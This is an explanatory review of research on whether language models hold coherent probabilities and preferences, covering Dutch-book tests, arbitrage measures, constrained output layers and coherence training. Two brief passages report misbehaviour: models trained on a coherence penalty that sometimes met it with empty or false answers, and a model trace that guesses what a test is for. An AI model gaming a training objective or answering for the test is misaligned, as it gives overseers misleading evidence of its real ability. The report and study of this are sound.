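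The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference forbids such reversals, including longer cycles through many baskets. Andrews proposes it as a test for AI systems because of a 1967 theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat, which states that purchases satisfy the axiom if and only if some well-behaved utility function explains them all. An efficiency index measures how severe the violations are. It is calculated by ignoring any comparison in which the rejected basket would have cost more than a given fraction of the budget, and finding the highest fraction at which the contradictions disappear. Both rejected baskets here cost three quarters of the budget, so the index is 0.75, whereas a consistent agent scores 1.

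Andrews reports that in 2023 Chen, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets of this kind in tasks about risk, time, food and sharing with others. Its average index exceeded 0.997 in each task, higher than people score in comparable experiments. However, each task involved only two goods and a fairly small number of budgets, and with more of both there are more chances for choices to contradict each other. Andrews also cites a later finding that compliance drops substantially when the prompt gives a model a professional role, such as economist or biotechnology expert.

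An agent could pass Afriat's test and still choose as if its credences changed from day to day. In 2015 the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published a test for that. Suppose the agent can buy rain tickets, which pay $1 if it rains on Saturday, and dry tickets, which pay $1 if it doesn't. On Monday rain tickets cost 60 cents and dry tickets 40 cents, and the agent spends $106 on 110 rain tickets and 100 dry ones. On Tuesday there is no news about the weather but the two prices have swapped, and it spends $10.60 on 10 rain tickets and 11 dry ones. The agent passes Afriat's test because Monday's purchase was far beyond Tuesday's budget. But unless the agent enjoys risk, no single credence explains both purchases. It would buy more rain tickets than dry ones at Monday's prices only if its credence in rain were at least 0.6, and more dry tickets than rain ones at Tuesday's prices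 only if that credence were at most 0.4.

This is the only one of these tests that checks beliefs and preferences together, so it comes closest to what people mean by a rational agent. As of August 2026, Andrews had found no study that applied it to a language model.

Most evidence on the expected-utility axioms comes instead from asking models direct questions. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and counted how often each model's decisions complied. Models that reason at length before answering complied consistently more often than models that answer at once. With reasoning switched on, the small open model Qwen3-4B accepted or refused gambles almost exactly according to their expected value.

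The reasoning models still departed from the theory in one way. When offered either a known 50% chance of a prize or an unknown chance of the same prize, they nearly always took the known chance. A single such choice breaks no axiom, because the agent may think the unknown chance is below 50%. But the agent violates the axioms if it still takes the known chance when the opposite outcome wins the prize, because coherent credences in an outcome and its opposite can't both be below 50%.

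Tak and colleagues also tried to disturb the models' choices with emotion, by prompting them to act afraid or angry or by altering their internal activations. Compliance with the axioms fell only modestly, but the preferences changed a great deal. For example, a prompt describing mild fear stopped the model from gambling at all. A model can therefore be nearly coherent within each conversation while its preferences differ sharply between conversations.

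Completeness poses its own difficulty because language models pick their words partly at random. When the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, is above zero, every word in the vocabulary has some chance of coming next. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that a model offered A or B may therefore answer with neither, so exact completeness is unattainable. The paper instead measures the probability that the model gives an answer from the menu. This is completeness only in the thin sense of picking something. A developer could secure it by blocking every other answer, and it doesn't show whether the model has a judgement about A and B.

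### How far off are stated probabilities?

Andrews and Sarkar ran the linear program on 15 models, including several released in 2026, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They used 100 stock-days (one stock on one date). For each stock-day, they gave the model the stock's returns over the previous 60 days and asked for the probabilities of 14 events about the next day. These were all the events that the four ranges can form, except the impossible event and the certain one. They asked each question in a fresh session, as if it came from a different user.

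The average arbitrage profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. In terms of distance, GPT-OSS-120B's answers were typically within 0.2 percentage points of a coherent set, while Mistral's needed corrections of about 20 points. Rounding could produce a profit of at most 0.00005, which is too small to explain even GPT-OSS-120B's failures. These failures were also uneven, with a profit of at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six.

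Systems designed to output probabilities break the axioms too. Jev, from the company TypeSafe, answers a yes/no question with a probability and no text. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested it on 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. In some items, the labels are that a passage implies a claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. Jev's probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.064 on average, about five times what its variation between repeated calls would produce. When it was asked about the three labels separately, its probabilities for them added up to 1.14.

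When Li and colleagues gave Jev the three labels as one multiple-choice question, its probabilities always added up to 1 because that format requires it. But this requirement didn't make them match its yes/no answers about the same labels, which differed by 0.09 on average.

### Questions asked apart and together

Much of this incoherence appears only when a model answers related questions separately. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models about sets of related future events, such as whether a film's review score would pass various thresholds. When they asked each question in a separate chat, almost every combination of model and rule allowed a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked the questions in one conversation, the number fell to three of 30 scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one of 30 for Gemma 4.

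Andrews and Sarkar saw the same with GPT-OSS-120B. Asking about all 14 events in one query removed nearly all of its arbitrage profit, leaving about as much as rounding would explain. These models can evidently apply the elementary rules when the related answers appear together, but they lack a store of credences that persists from one conversation to the next. If this is right, a constraint within a single reply would mostly enforce what good models already do, and the harder engineering problem is making separate replies agree.

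Models are less coherent when the events are more closely linked. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions about two stocks jointly, such as whether both would fall sharply on the same day, the arbitrage profit of GPT-OSS-120B rose by 0.0024, which was more than its total on the single-stock questions. Part of that rise could come from asking more questions, so they also compared sets of equal size. Arbitrage profit was higher in the sets where the joint events added up exactly to one of the single events, by 0.001 for pairs of stocks and 0.002 for pairs of days.

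Remarks with no bearing on the forecast can raise incoherence by an order of magnitude. Andrews and Sarkar added a short note from the user to each query. The largest increases came when the user expressed optimism about the stock or, while admitting to being an amateur, guessed that the probability was around 70%, but mentioning that morning's coffee also had a significant effect. Optimism could be weak evidence that the price will rise, but it should then shift all 14 answers together, and it didn't. Adding a relevant news headline about the company also made the answers considerably less coherent. Real users often include headlines, hunches and small talk, so tests with tidy prompts probably understate incoherence in everyday use.

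### Unstable answers and contradictory judgements

A model whose answers vary at random will look incoherent even if its typical answers are coherent. Averaging repeated answers would remove this kind of incoherence, but it helped GPT-OSS-120B only a little, because 95% of its answers were identical across five attempts. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) separated random variation from incoherence in the typical answers of seven newer models.

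Potash's test uses the law of total probability, which requires an agent's credence in a statement to equal the average of its credences under each possible hypothesis, weighted by how likely it thinks each hypothesis is. In one item, several newspapers report on whether a textile plant will close, and their past records are evidence of which are careful. The correct probability that the *Gazette*, one of these newspapers, is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the *Gazette* is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless. The overall chance must then be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked for all five numbers in separate calls and compared the model's direct answer for the overall chance with the one its other four answers implied.

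The table gives the gap between the two in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). Near a probability of 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings to find how much of the gap persists. The judgements contradict each other if the gap keeps the same sign across wordings, but the answers are merely unstable if the sign changes.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent part | Reasoning tokens per answer |
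|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

(The persistent part is a root mean square over a subset of the items, so a few bad failures can push it above the average gap, as they did for DeepSeek.)

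GLM and Gemini have the same average gap for different reasons. GLM's gap comes mostly from random variation between answers, which a user could reduce by asking several times and averaging. Gemini would repeat the same contradictions. The samples were small, and Potash could rule out a gap made up entirely of random variation only for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. A developer also couldn't correct the contradictions by subtracting a common bias, because each model erred upwards on some items and downwards on others.

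All seven models did almost perfectly on the simpler items that stated every probability, which require little more than arithmetic. Gaps appeared when a claim combined several sub-claims and the evidence was given in words such as "usually". On those items the average gap reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku, so testing only on textbook problems would miss most of the incoherence.

### Does incoherence signal error?

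If coherence predicted accuracy, developers could grade forecasts about 2035 today. Across the 15 models in Andrews and Sarkar's study, the ranking by arbitrage profit nearly matched the ranking by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect match). But a large gain in coherence went with a small gain in accuracy, since the profits differed by a factor of about a hundred while the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

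Paleka and colleagues found a similar link in 2024 among forecasters built on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it varied greatly between rules. Violations of the ratio rule for conditional probability correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. For the negation rule, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the models that handled negation better tended to forecast slightly worse.

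Correlations between coherence and forecasting accuracy across models are hard to interpret, because a more capable model may be better at both. Paleka and colleagues examined this possibility using scores on a general knowledge test, which had correlations of only 0.55 and 0.38 with forecasting accuracy. General ability therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole link between accuracy and coherence on conditional probabilities, though the study included too few forecasters to be sure.

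Potash's evidence avoids the problem by comparing answers within each model. In all seven models, items with larger gaps had larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Where the gap exceeded 0.5, the direct answer's average error was two to five times as large as where the gap was under 0.1. Part of this is arithmetic, because if two estimates of the same quantity disagree, at least one is wrong. A large gap is still a warning that needs no answer key, but it doesn't show which estimate is wrong. On Gemini's incoherent items, the figure implied by its other answers was closer to the truth than the direct answer 64% of the time, compared with only 28% on Haiku's. A repair procedure that always used the same one of these two estimates would help one model and harm the other.

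Making a forecaster more coherent doesn't reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a wrapper around GPT-4o-mini that asked it logically related questions and replaced its answers with the consistent set a bettor would have used to exploit its inconsistencies. Violations of the targeted rule fell, but violations of other rules and forecasting error didn't reliably fall. This is compatible with the accuracy theorem, which guarantees a better total score on a set of related questions but not a better answer to the one question a user asked.

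The wrapper didn't guarantee consistency even on the rule it was meant to enforce. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 to three successive paraphrases of one question, averaging each with the next gives 0.55 and 0.65, which still differ.

Confidence can also make a model look coherent. The forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by 150% passes every check, and so would a model that had memorised the stock prices it was supposed to predict. Milder confidence also improves scores, since probabilities near 0 and 1 leave less room for a pair to miss a total of 1. To control for this, Li and colleagues compared Jev with Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model, separately on the pairs where both models gave similar probabilities. Jev was still far more coherent, with an average miss of 0.028 against 0.257. A developer who rewarded coherence without such controls, and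 without checking outcomes, could end up rewarding dogmatism.

### Updating on evidence

The tests described so far compare credences held at one time. Conditionalization also requires an agent to revise its credences correctly when it gets new evidence. To test this, Filbry and colleagues invented a world of eight protein classes in which every relevant probability was known, so they could compute the Bayesian posterior exactly. Each model chose up to six experiments, one after another, to identify a protein's class. Without reasoning, the models' final probability for the true class was at least 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian agent's. With reasoning, recent models came very close to the exact posterior, and their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes.

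A harder version of the task had no exact formula, and simulation was the only practical method. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified simulation as the method to use, but without code execution it either fabricated simulation results or used crude approximations. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian agent.

Potash, by contrast, found no benefit from longer reasoning. The two most coherent models in the table used the fewest tokens, and when a model reasoned for longer on some wordings of a question than on others, the longer attempts were no more coherent. These contrasting results are compatible if a model needs enough reasoning to do the calculation but gains little from more. Filbry and colleagues observed models using thousands of unnecessary tokens to re-check a correct posterior.

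To be coherent, an agent's present credence should also equal its expected future credence. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.5 now, but expects to move to either 0.8 or 0.4, with equal chances, after looking at the morning sky. Its expected future credence is 0.6, not 0.5. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) shows that a bettor who trades with such a forecaster before and after the update can secure up to D / (1 + D) of its initial wealth, where D is the difference between the two credences. In this example, D is 0.1, so the limit is about 9%.

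The incoherence ratio compares the systematic shift in credence with the ordinary response to evidence. The forecaster's credence will move by +0.3 or −0.1, which gives an average of +0.1 and a variance of 0.04. The ratio is therefore 0.1² / 0.04 = 0.25. A Bayesian's average change in credence is zero, so the ratio is also zero.

Reason and colleagues applied the measure to statistical prediction models, not chatbots. TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data, made the most accurate predictions on seven of eight datasets. But accuracy at one moment evidently doesn't ensure coherent updating, since TabPFN's ratio on all five classification datasets was at least ten times that of a method that was nearly coherent but generally less accurate.

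The incoherence also affected decisions. A model choosing which data to collect next can calculate the value of an observation with either of two formulas, which are equivalent if the model is coherent. For eight approximate models, the two formulas led to different choices in 26% to 80% of cases. The harm from a wrong choice depended on the model's accuracy and was not correlated with the incoherence ratio. Two of the models were about equally incoherent, but a disagreement between the formulas did more than eight times as much harm for the less accurate one.

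### Stated credences and the credences behind decisions

All the results on probability in language models depend on how researchers extract the probabilities, and a model may not have a single probability for each statement. Li and colleagues measured the credences of Qwen3.8-27B in two ways. When the model wrote out its probabilities for a statement and its negation, they missed a total of 1 by 0.122 on average and usually summed to more than 1. When the researchers instead used the probabilities the network gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word, the average miss was 0.293 and the sums tended to be less than 1. In 196 of 480 pairs, this second method gave both the statement and its negation a probability below one half. At least some of the measured incoherence therefore comes from the extraction method.

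Stated preferences are no more reliable. In one reasoning trace that Tak and colleagues published, the model Qwen3-8B chooses between $20 and $30. The trace includes a statement that an AI can't receive money and repeated speculation about what the questioner expects. It concludes with "Indifferent", but the model's answer was $30. On a questionnaire, that answer counts as a sensible preference for more money, but the trace looks more like a guess about what the test was for.

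Andrews describes a study in which Yamin and colleagues asked models for probabilities in decision tasks and found that those probabilities didn't fully account for the models' choices. An engineer who makes the stated probabilities coherent could therefore leave the decisions as incoherent as before. Checking this would require a test of choices under uncertainty, such as Echenique and Saito's, on the same model before and after adding the constraint.

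## Can a system's design guarantee coherence?

A language model's coherence varies with the wording of the question and the surrounding text, so a developer who needs coherence every time has to build it into the system. Several designs guarantee it for a fixed list of events, and sometimes also improve accuracy. But someone first has to write down the events and the rules that connect them, and no list covers everything an agent can say in ordinary language.

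### One distribution behind every answer

A Bayesian network is a compact way to write down one probability distribution over many variables. Its author lists the variables, decides which ones directly influence which, and gives each variable's probability for every state of the variables that influence it. Suppose snow can make a train late, and a late train can make a commuter miss a meeting. Five numbers describe the whole situation:

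- The probability of snow is 0.1.
- The train is late with probability 0.6 if it snows and 0.2 if it doesn't.
- The commuter misses the meeting with probability 0.5 if the train is late and 0.1 if it is on time.

Multiplying along the chain gives the probability of each of the eight combinations. For example, the joint probability of snow, a late train and a missed meeting is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.03. Every other answer is a sum of such products or a ratio of such sums. The commuter misses the meeting with probability 0.196, of which 0.034 comes from snowy days, so the probability of snow given a missed meeting is 0.034 / 0.196, or about 0.17. These answers satisfy the probability axioms even if the five numbers are inaccurate. They could still be wrong if snow also closes the office, because in this network snow affects the meeting only through the train.

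A probabilistic program works the same way. It is ordinary code that makes random choices, so it defines a distribution over its possible runs.

A chain of 30 yes-or-no variables needs only 59 numbers, whereas a full table needs over a billion. The saving in storage doesn't always carry over to computation. In a chain, the program can process one variable at a time, but when many variables influence one another, the intermediate tables can grow exponentially. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) compared several systems on adding handwritten digits. DeepProbLog, which combines a neural network with exact inference in a probabilistic program, took 58 seconds per pass through the training data with two digits. With 16 digits, it exceeded the limit of five seconds per example.

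Sampling takes less computation than exact inference, and it preserves coherence as long as every answer comes from the same sample. Suppose a program simulates 1,000 mornings and counts how often a commuter misses a meeting. If it runs a new simulation for each question, it may report 0.19 for missing the meeting and 0.80 for making it, which don't add up to 1. If it answers every question from the same 1,000 mornings, its answers are slightly inaccurate but coherent, because the proportions form a probability distribution.

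### Softmax and its limits

Most developers constrain a neural network's last layer because they don't want to replace the network with a hand-built model. The simplest such layer, softmax, is already standard. It raises the number e to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities are always positive and sum to 1, so they are coherent for any single list of mutually exclusive options. The calculation takes almost no time, and the designer only has to supply the list.

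Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, tested whether a system's answers to several such questions about the same thing agree. Joy gave 2,500 short texts to Jev and to Laya, a small model that also returns probabilities over a list of options. Each model chose a specific label for the text, then a broad category, and then a specific label on the assumption that each category in turn was correct. The probabilities summed to 1 within every question, apart from rounding, but a category's probability often differed from the total for its labels. Making the two agree would have required moving an average of 22% to 35% of Jev's probability between categories, depending on the dataset, and 42% to 69% of Laya's. According to Li and colleagues, Jev's developer warns that answers to separately asked questions need not satisfy such identities.

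A developer could remove these conflicts by asking only for specific labels and adding up their probabilities to get each category's probability. Another way is to ask for the category first and multiply its probability by the probability of each label within it. Both methods give coherent answers, but they aren't equally accurate. On a set of customer requests with 150 possible labels, asking for the category first made Jev 22.9 percentage points less accurate than asking only for labels, but made Laya 21.3 points more accurate. On another dataset, asking for the category first raised Laya's accuracy by 9.2 points but also increased the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy from 0.046 to 0.124. Since both methods are coherent, a developer needs to test them on examples with known answers to decide which to use.

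### Layers that enforce logical rules

Softmax doesn't suit labels that can apply together, such as "cat" and "animal". *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks* (2020) introduced a classifier whose predictions always respect a hierarchy of classes. If the network gives "cat" 0.8 and "animal" only 0.6, the classifier raises "animal" to 0.8. The designer only has to supply the hierarchy. The classifier still outperformed earlier models on 20 common benchmarks, according to *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021).

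However, this rule is only one consequence of the probability axioms. If a picture shows a single creature and the network gives "cat" 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, the probability of "animal" must be at least 0.9, but the layer requires only 0.5.

*Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2022) describes a layer that enforces all the axioms for its labels, because it produces one distribution over their combinations. Like the layer in the driving example, it sets the probability of every forbidden combination to zero and rescales the rest. Suppose the network treats three labels as independent and gives "cat" 0.5, "dog" 0.2 and "animal" 0.6. The forbidden combinations, which have a cat or dog but no animal, have a total probability of 0.24. After the layer removes them and divides the rest by 0.76, "cat" has probability 0.39, "dog" 0.16 and "animal" 0.79.

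No computer could list every combination of many labels, so Ahmed and colleagues compile the rules into a circuit of additions and multiplications that finds the remaining total without such a list. They compared the layer with an ordinary network and with one penalized during training for breaking the rules. In one task, the networks had to trace the easiest route across a 12-by-12 map from the game Warcraft II. In another, they were given a person's ranking of six kinds of sushi and had to predict the same person's ranking of four more.

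| Task | Method | Valid answers | Entirely correct answers | Individual labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Ordinary network | 56.9% | 55.0% | 97.7% |
| Route | Penalty in training | 61.2% | 59.4% | 97.7% |
| Route | Semantic probabilistic layer | 100% | 78.2% | 96.3% |
| Sushi | Ordinary network | 2.7% | 1.0% | 75.8% |
| Sushi | Penalty in training | 69.8% | 15.0% | 72.4% |
| Sushi | Semantic probabilistic layer | 100% | 20.8% | 72.4% |

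The layer produced many more entirely correct answers but slightly fewer correct individual labels. One reason is that a valid route can be nearly as good as the best one while crossing different squares.

The sushi task is also a small example of hard-coded preference axioms. A valid answer ranks the four kinds of sushi in a strict order, so it is complete and contains no cycles. The ordinary network nearly always failed to produce one. But the layer predicts someone else's preferences, so the guarantee would cover an agent's own choices only if the agent chose according to the ranking the layer outputs.

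Speed is the main drawback. The circuit for the route task reached a size of about ten billion. When Konathala and colleagues ran the layer on a step-by-step version of the task, it exceeded their five-second limit even on the 12-by-12 map.

### Projection layers

A projection layer leaves an output alone if it obeys the rules and otherwise moves it to a nearby point that does. It suits linear rules, such as "these credences sum to 1". Zhao and colleagues' layer tries combinations of rules that might be binding, moves the output to where those rules hold exactly, and keeps the nearest result that obeys all the rules. With m rules, it may have to try up to 2^m − 1 combinations, so the amount of computation grows quickly as rules are added.

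In one test, the network had to solve small optimisation problems with five outputs. A network trained with penalties broke every equality rule, by 0.016 on average, while one with the projection layer broke none and came close to the best achievable result. The projection layer took 1,298 milliseconds to solve 1,000 problems, compared with 1.17 for the penalised network. A version that tries fewer combinations took 714 milliseconds with no loss of quality. Both versions are slow for neural networks but were much faster than a conventional solver, which took nearly 26 seconds.

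The ratio rule for conditional probability isn't linear, because it multiplies one credence by another. In *HardNet++*, Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026) handle such rules by repeatedly making a linear approximation near the current output and taking a step towards the region where the rules hold. They prove that the violations shrink towards zero under certain conditions on the rules, but a system that stops after finitely many steps may still break them slightly. In a task of steering a robot past an obstacle, the largest violation after 500 steps was 0.058. The quantity being minimised was on average 1.4% higher for the robot's plans than for the best possible plans, compared with 25% higher for a network trained with penalties.

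For the ratio rule, a designer can avoid the approximation. If the network outputs the probability of clouds and the probability of rain given clouds, the system can multiply the two to get the probability of clouds and rain together, and the rule holds exactly.

The method in *CASPER* is much faster but guarantees less. It sets the variables one at a time, and whenever the value the network scores highest would break a rule, it raises the score of the best permitted value just above it. On 30-by-30 maps, every route it produced was valid. The approximate methods that finished produced valid routes less than 7% of the time, and the exact methods ran out of time. Only 12.1% of *CASPER*'s routes were optimal, compared with 5.1% for an ordinary network. Preparing the rules can still take exponential time if many variables constrain one another.

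This guarantee covers the system's top choice, not its credences. Konathala and colleagues give an example in which a shape is known to be yellow, but the network gives yellow 0.3 and two other colours 0.5 and 0.2. The layer changes these to 0.405, 0.395 and 0.2. Yellow is now the top choice, but the system still gives a total probability of 0.595 to colours that the rule excludes. This may be enough for a robot that acts only on its top choice, but an agent that weighs risks needs its probabilities to follow the rule too.

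Conditional rules such as "if the patient is pregnant, don't recommend this drug" are harder to guarantee because different rules apply to different inputs. *DisjunctiveNet* (Pal and Li, 2026) guarantees compliance with such rules, but the number of cases its exact method must consider grows exponentially with the number of rules active at once. In a simpler version the growth is only linear, but the constraints are too loose to guarantee compliance in general.

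A projection can also produce valid but unrealistic answers. *Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary* describes this problem in synthetic data generators. In a synthetic taxi record, the drop-off must come after the pick-up. A layer that moves each invalid drop-off to the earliest valid time makes every record valid. But if the layer has to correct nearly every record, nearly every trip lasts almost no time, and the standard quality checks don't detect this.

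Coherence repairs can go wrong in the same way. If a model gives "rain" a probability of 0.3 and "rain and wind" 0.4, the nearest coherent pair is 0.35 and 0.35, which implies that wind is certain if it rains, although the model never indicated that. *Generate in the Chart* instead computes the constrained quantity from parts that can't break the rule, such as a pick-up time plus a positive duration. On four datasets, this reproduced the real gaps up to 25 times more closely than the projection layer did. In the weather example, the system would get the probability of rain and the probability of wind given rain from the model, then multiply them.

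### Networks built from logical theories

Nye (2025), in *Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures*, proposes building logic into the whole network instead of its last layer. Each logical connective becomes a small layer of its own. The layer for "and" computes

σ(β(x + y − 1.5)),

where x and y are truth values, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how sharply it does so. With β at 10, two true inputs give 0.993, and one true and one false input give 0.007. As β increases, these values approach 1 and 0.

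Nye writes that the design makes logical violations "mathematically impossible". That is true only as β approaches infinity, and only for inputs that are exactly true or false. With β at 10, the layer for "not" turns a credence of 0.6 into 0.12, so the credences in a statement and its negation sum to 0.72 instead of 1. Increasing β makes this worse, because the layer's output approaches 0. The design therefore doesn't enforce the probability axioms, and Nye leaves probabilistic logic to future work.

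Even for true-or-false statements, the guarantee is limited. The network works out whether a formula is true given the values of its parts, but it doesn't check whether a set of statements could all be true together. If it receives "the shop is open" and "the shop is closed" as separate inputs, both marked true, it will calculate from both. It also can't learn any function outside its built-in logic, so it might serve as a component for checking arguments but couldn't replace a language model.

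### Repairing answers after the model gives them

A developer who can't change a model can still correct its output. The natural way to repair incoherent probabilities is to replace them with the nearest coherent set, which can't increase the total squared error. But which set is nearest depends on the measure of distance, and the choice of measure can matter a great deal for unlikely events.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.94, 0.15 and 0.05 to three mutually exclusive outcomes, one of which must occur. These sum to 1.14, exceeding 1 by the same amount that Li and colleagues found on average for Jev. Moving to the nearest coherent point by ordinary straight-line distance subtracts the same amount from each probability and gives 0.893, 0.103 and 0.003. Dividing each by 1.14 instead gives 0.825, 0.132 and 0.044.

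If the first outcome occurs, subtraction lowers the total squared error from 0.029 to 0.022, while division raises it to 0.050. But subtraction also cuts the probability of the third outcome by a factor of 15. If that outcome is a dam failure, division may be the safer repair, even though it lacks the guarantee about squared error.

Early work on language models repaired yes-or-no beliefs. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) stored a model's answers about animals and plants, with its confidence in each, and used a solver to reduce conflicts between them. The solver looked for the set of answers with the smallest total penalty for broken rules and overruled answers. For example, the model had said that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. Rejecting "plant" would have clashed with other beliefs, such as "a pine is a tree", so the solver rejected "vertebrate".

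With this repair, the share of applicable rules that the answers satisfied rose from 72.5% to 96.0%. Accuracy rose from 69.3 to 85.8 on a score that counts both false positives and missed truths. Kassner and colleagues didn't retrain the model, but they had to collect 2,612 rules.

BeliefBank didn't guarantee consistency, because breaking these rules carried only a finite penalty. The solver could also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The model correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats have tails and catch mice. Several weak rules connected such features with cats, and together they outweighed the rule against the conclusion, so the solver changed the answer to say that a rat is a cat. Making every rule absolute wouldn't have been safe, because many were only rules of thumb.

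ConCoRD, described in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (2022), reduced the need for handwritten rules. One model generated several candidate answers to each question, and a second predicted how the answers to different questions related logically. An inference procedure then chose a set of answers that was likely and consistent. This method is easier to apply to new topics, but errors in the second model's predictions limit how consistent the answers can be.

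Imposing a constraint only after training can work nearly as well as training with it, but not always. When Konathala and colleagues added their layer to a trained network, it found the optimal route on 78.3% of the 12-by-12 maps, compared with 78.7% when they trained the network with the layer. But when Zhao and colleagues applied their projection only after training, their robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached its goal.

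### The gap between listed variables and open language

All these guarantees apply to symbols that a designer has listed, but a language model's output is mostly sentences. Suppose a constrained layer assigns a probability of 0.2 to rain and 0.8 to no rain, and the model then writes that the user will almost certainly need an umbrella. The two probabilities are coherent, but no rule applies to the sentence. Designers can also constrain text, for instance by forcing or forbidding particular phrases, but there are too many ways to contradict an earlier statement for a list to exclude them all.

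Replies that are coherent within each conversation can also conflict across conversations. Andrews and Sarkar found that irrelevant details in a prompt can make a model's forecasts much less coherent. Such details could also shift a pair of answers while leaving it coherent. Suppose one user asks about the weather and gets 0.2 for rain and 0.8 for no rain, while another adds an irrelevant remark and gets 0.4 and 0.6. Each pair sums to 1, but a bettor could buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains for 20 cents in the first conversation and sell it for 40 in the second. To prevent this, the system would have to take its credence in rain from the same store in both conversations, much as BeliefBank kept its answers in one memory, and irrelevant remarks would have to leave the stored value unchanged.

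A shared store works only if the system can identify when two sentences are about the same thing. Kassner and colleagues quote an exchange in which a model answered that oxygen is colourless, that it is blue, that plants produce oxygen, and that the gas plants produce is green. A solver cannot find the contradictions until something has translated "the gas plants produce" into "oxygen" and supplied the rule that nothing colourless is blue or green. Kassner and colleagues suggest using another language model to match sentences with rules, but the solver's guarantee would then depend on matches that are not themselves guaranteed to be correct.

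A bad translation of sentences into variables can hide a contradiction or create an error. If the system treats "rain in London tomorrow" and "a wet day in the capital tomorrow" as separate variables, it can give them credences of 0.7 and 0.4 without breaking any rule. If it treats "rain tomorrow" as the same variable on Monday and on Tuesday, it has to assign the same credence to rain on two different days. The hard constraint causes this mistake, since an unconstrained model could give each day its own forecast.

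Zhao and colleagues warn that their guarantees don't ensure that their list of constraints is complete. A complete list is a realistic aim for an agent whose actions depend only on a few variables. Suppose a purchasing agent can order only what maximises expected profit under one fixed model of prices, stock and demand. Its orders will fit a single set of credences, whatever it writes to its suppliers. But if a language model reads the invoices and enters the prices, a misread decimal point can still lead to a coherent order that is ten times too large.

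## What happens when a model is trained to be coherent?

A constraint on listed variables can't cover most of what a language model writes. Training might, because it changes the weights behind every answer, but it can't guarantee that any particular answer will be coherent. In experiments on small models, penalising sure losses almost eliminated contradictions between a statement and its negation, and reduced disagreements between answers to the same question in two formats. But in some runs the models achieved this by giving empty or false answers, and preventing that required a separate reward for accuracy.

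### Why learning to predict text isn't enough

Language models first learn to predict the next word of existing text. The training loss scores each prediction separately, so it never compares a model's answers to two related questions. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes several familiar failures, including confident wrong answers, to this way of scoring, because many inconsistencies can't be seen in any single answer.

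A model can predict text perfectly and still be incoherent, as Dragonevskiy shows in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) with an example corpus by two authors. Suppose one author always writes that the river Amber is longer than the river Birch, and the other always writes the opposite. They write equally often, but the first uses a formal style 80% of the time and the second only 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a formal passage comes from the first author with probability 0.8. A perfect predictor therefore gives "the Amber is longer" a probability of 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2 after a casual one.

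A bettor can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the Amber is the longer river for 20 cents in a casual conversation, sell an identical ticket for 80 cents in a formal one, and keep 60 cents whichever river is longer, an arbitrage profit of 30 cents per dollar staked. More text wouldn't remove this gap, because the predictor already matches the text exactly.

One objection is that both answers are rational, since style is evidence about who is writing. Dragonevskiy accepts this for a system whose job is to continue text, but replies that people who use an assistant choose their own style, and their choice carries no evidence about rivers. This reply is convincing for rivers, but it relies on the developer to judge correctly which wordings carry the same information. "Has the strike at the plant ended?" suggests that there was a strike, while "Is there a strike at the plant?" doesn't. Training a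 model to treat these questions alike would train it to ignore evidence.

The theorem also applies only to training a model to imitate text. If developers instead score answers against the facts, and style doesn't predict the facts, the best answer is the same in both styles.

### Are language models bound to be incoherent?

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein identifies a different fault, in the step that turns next-word probabilities into an answer. Suppose A and B can't both happen, and a model divides its confidence among three views of how likely they are.

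| View | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
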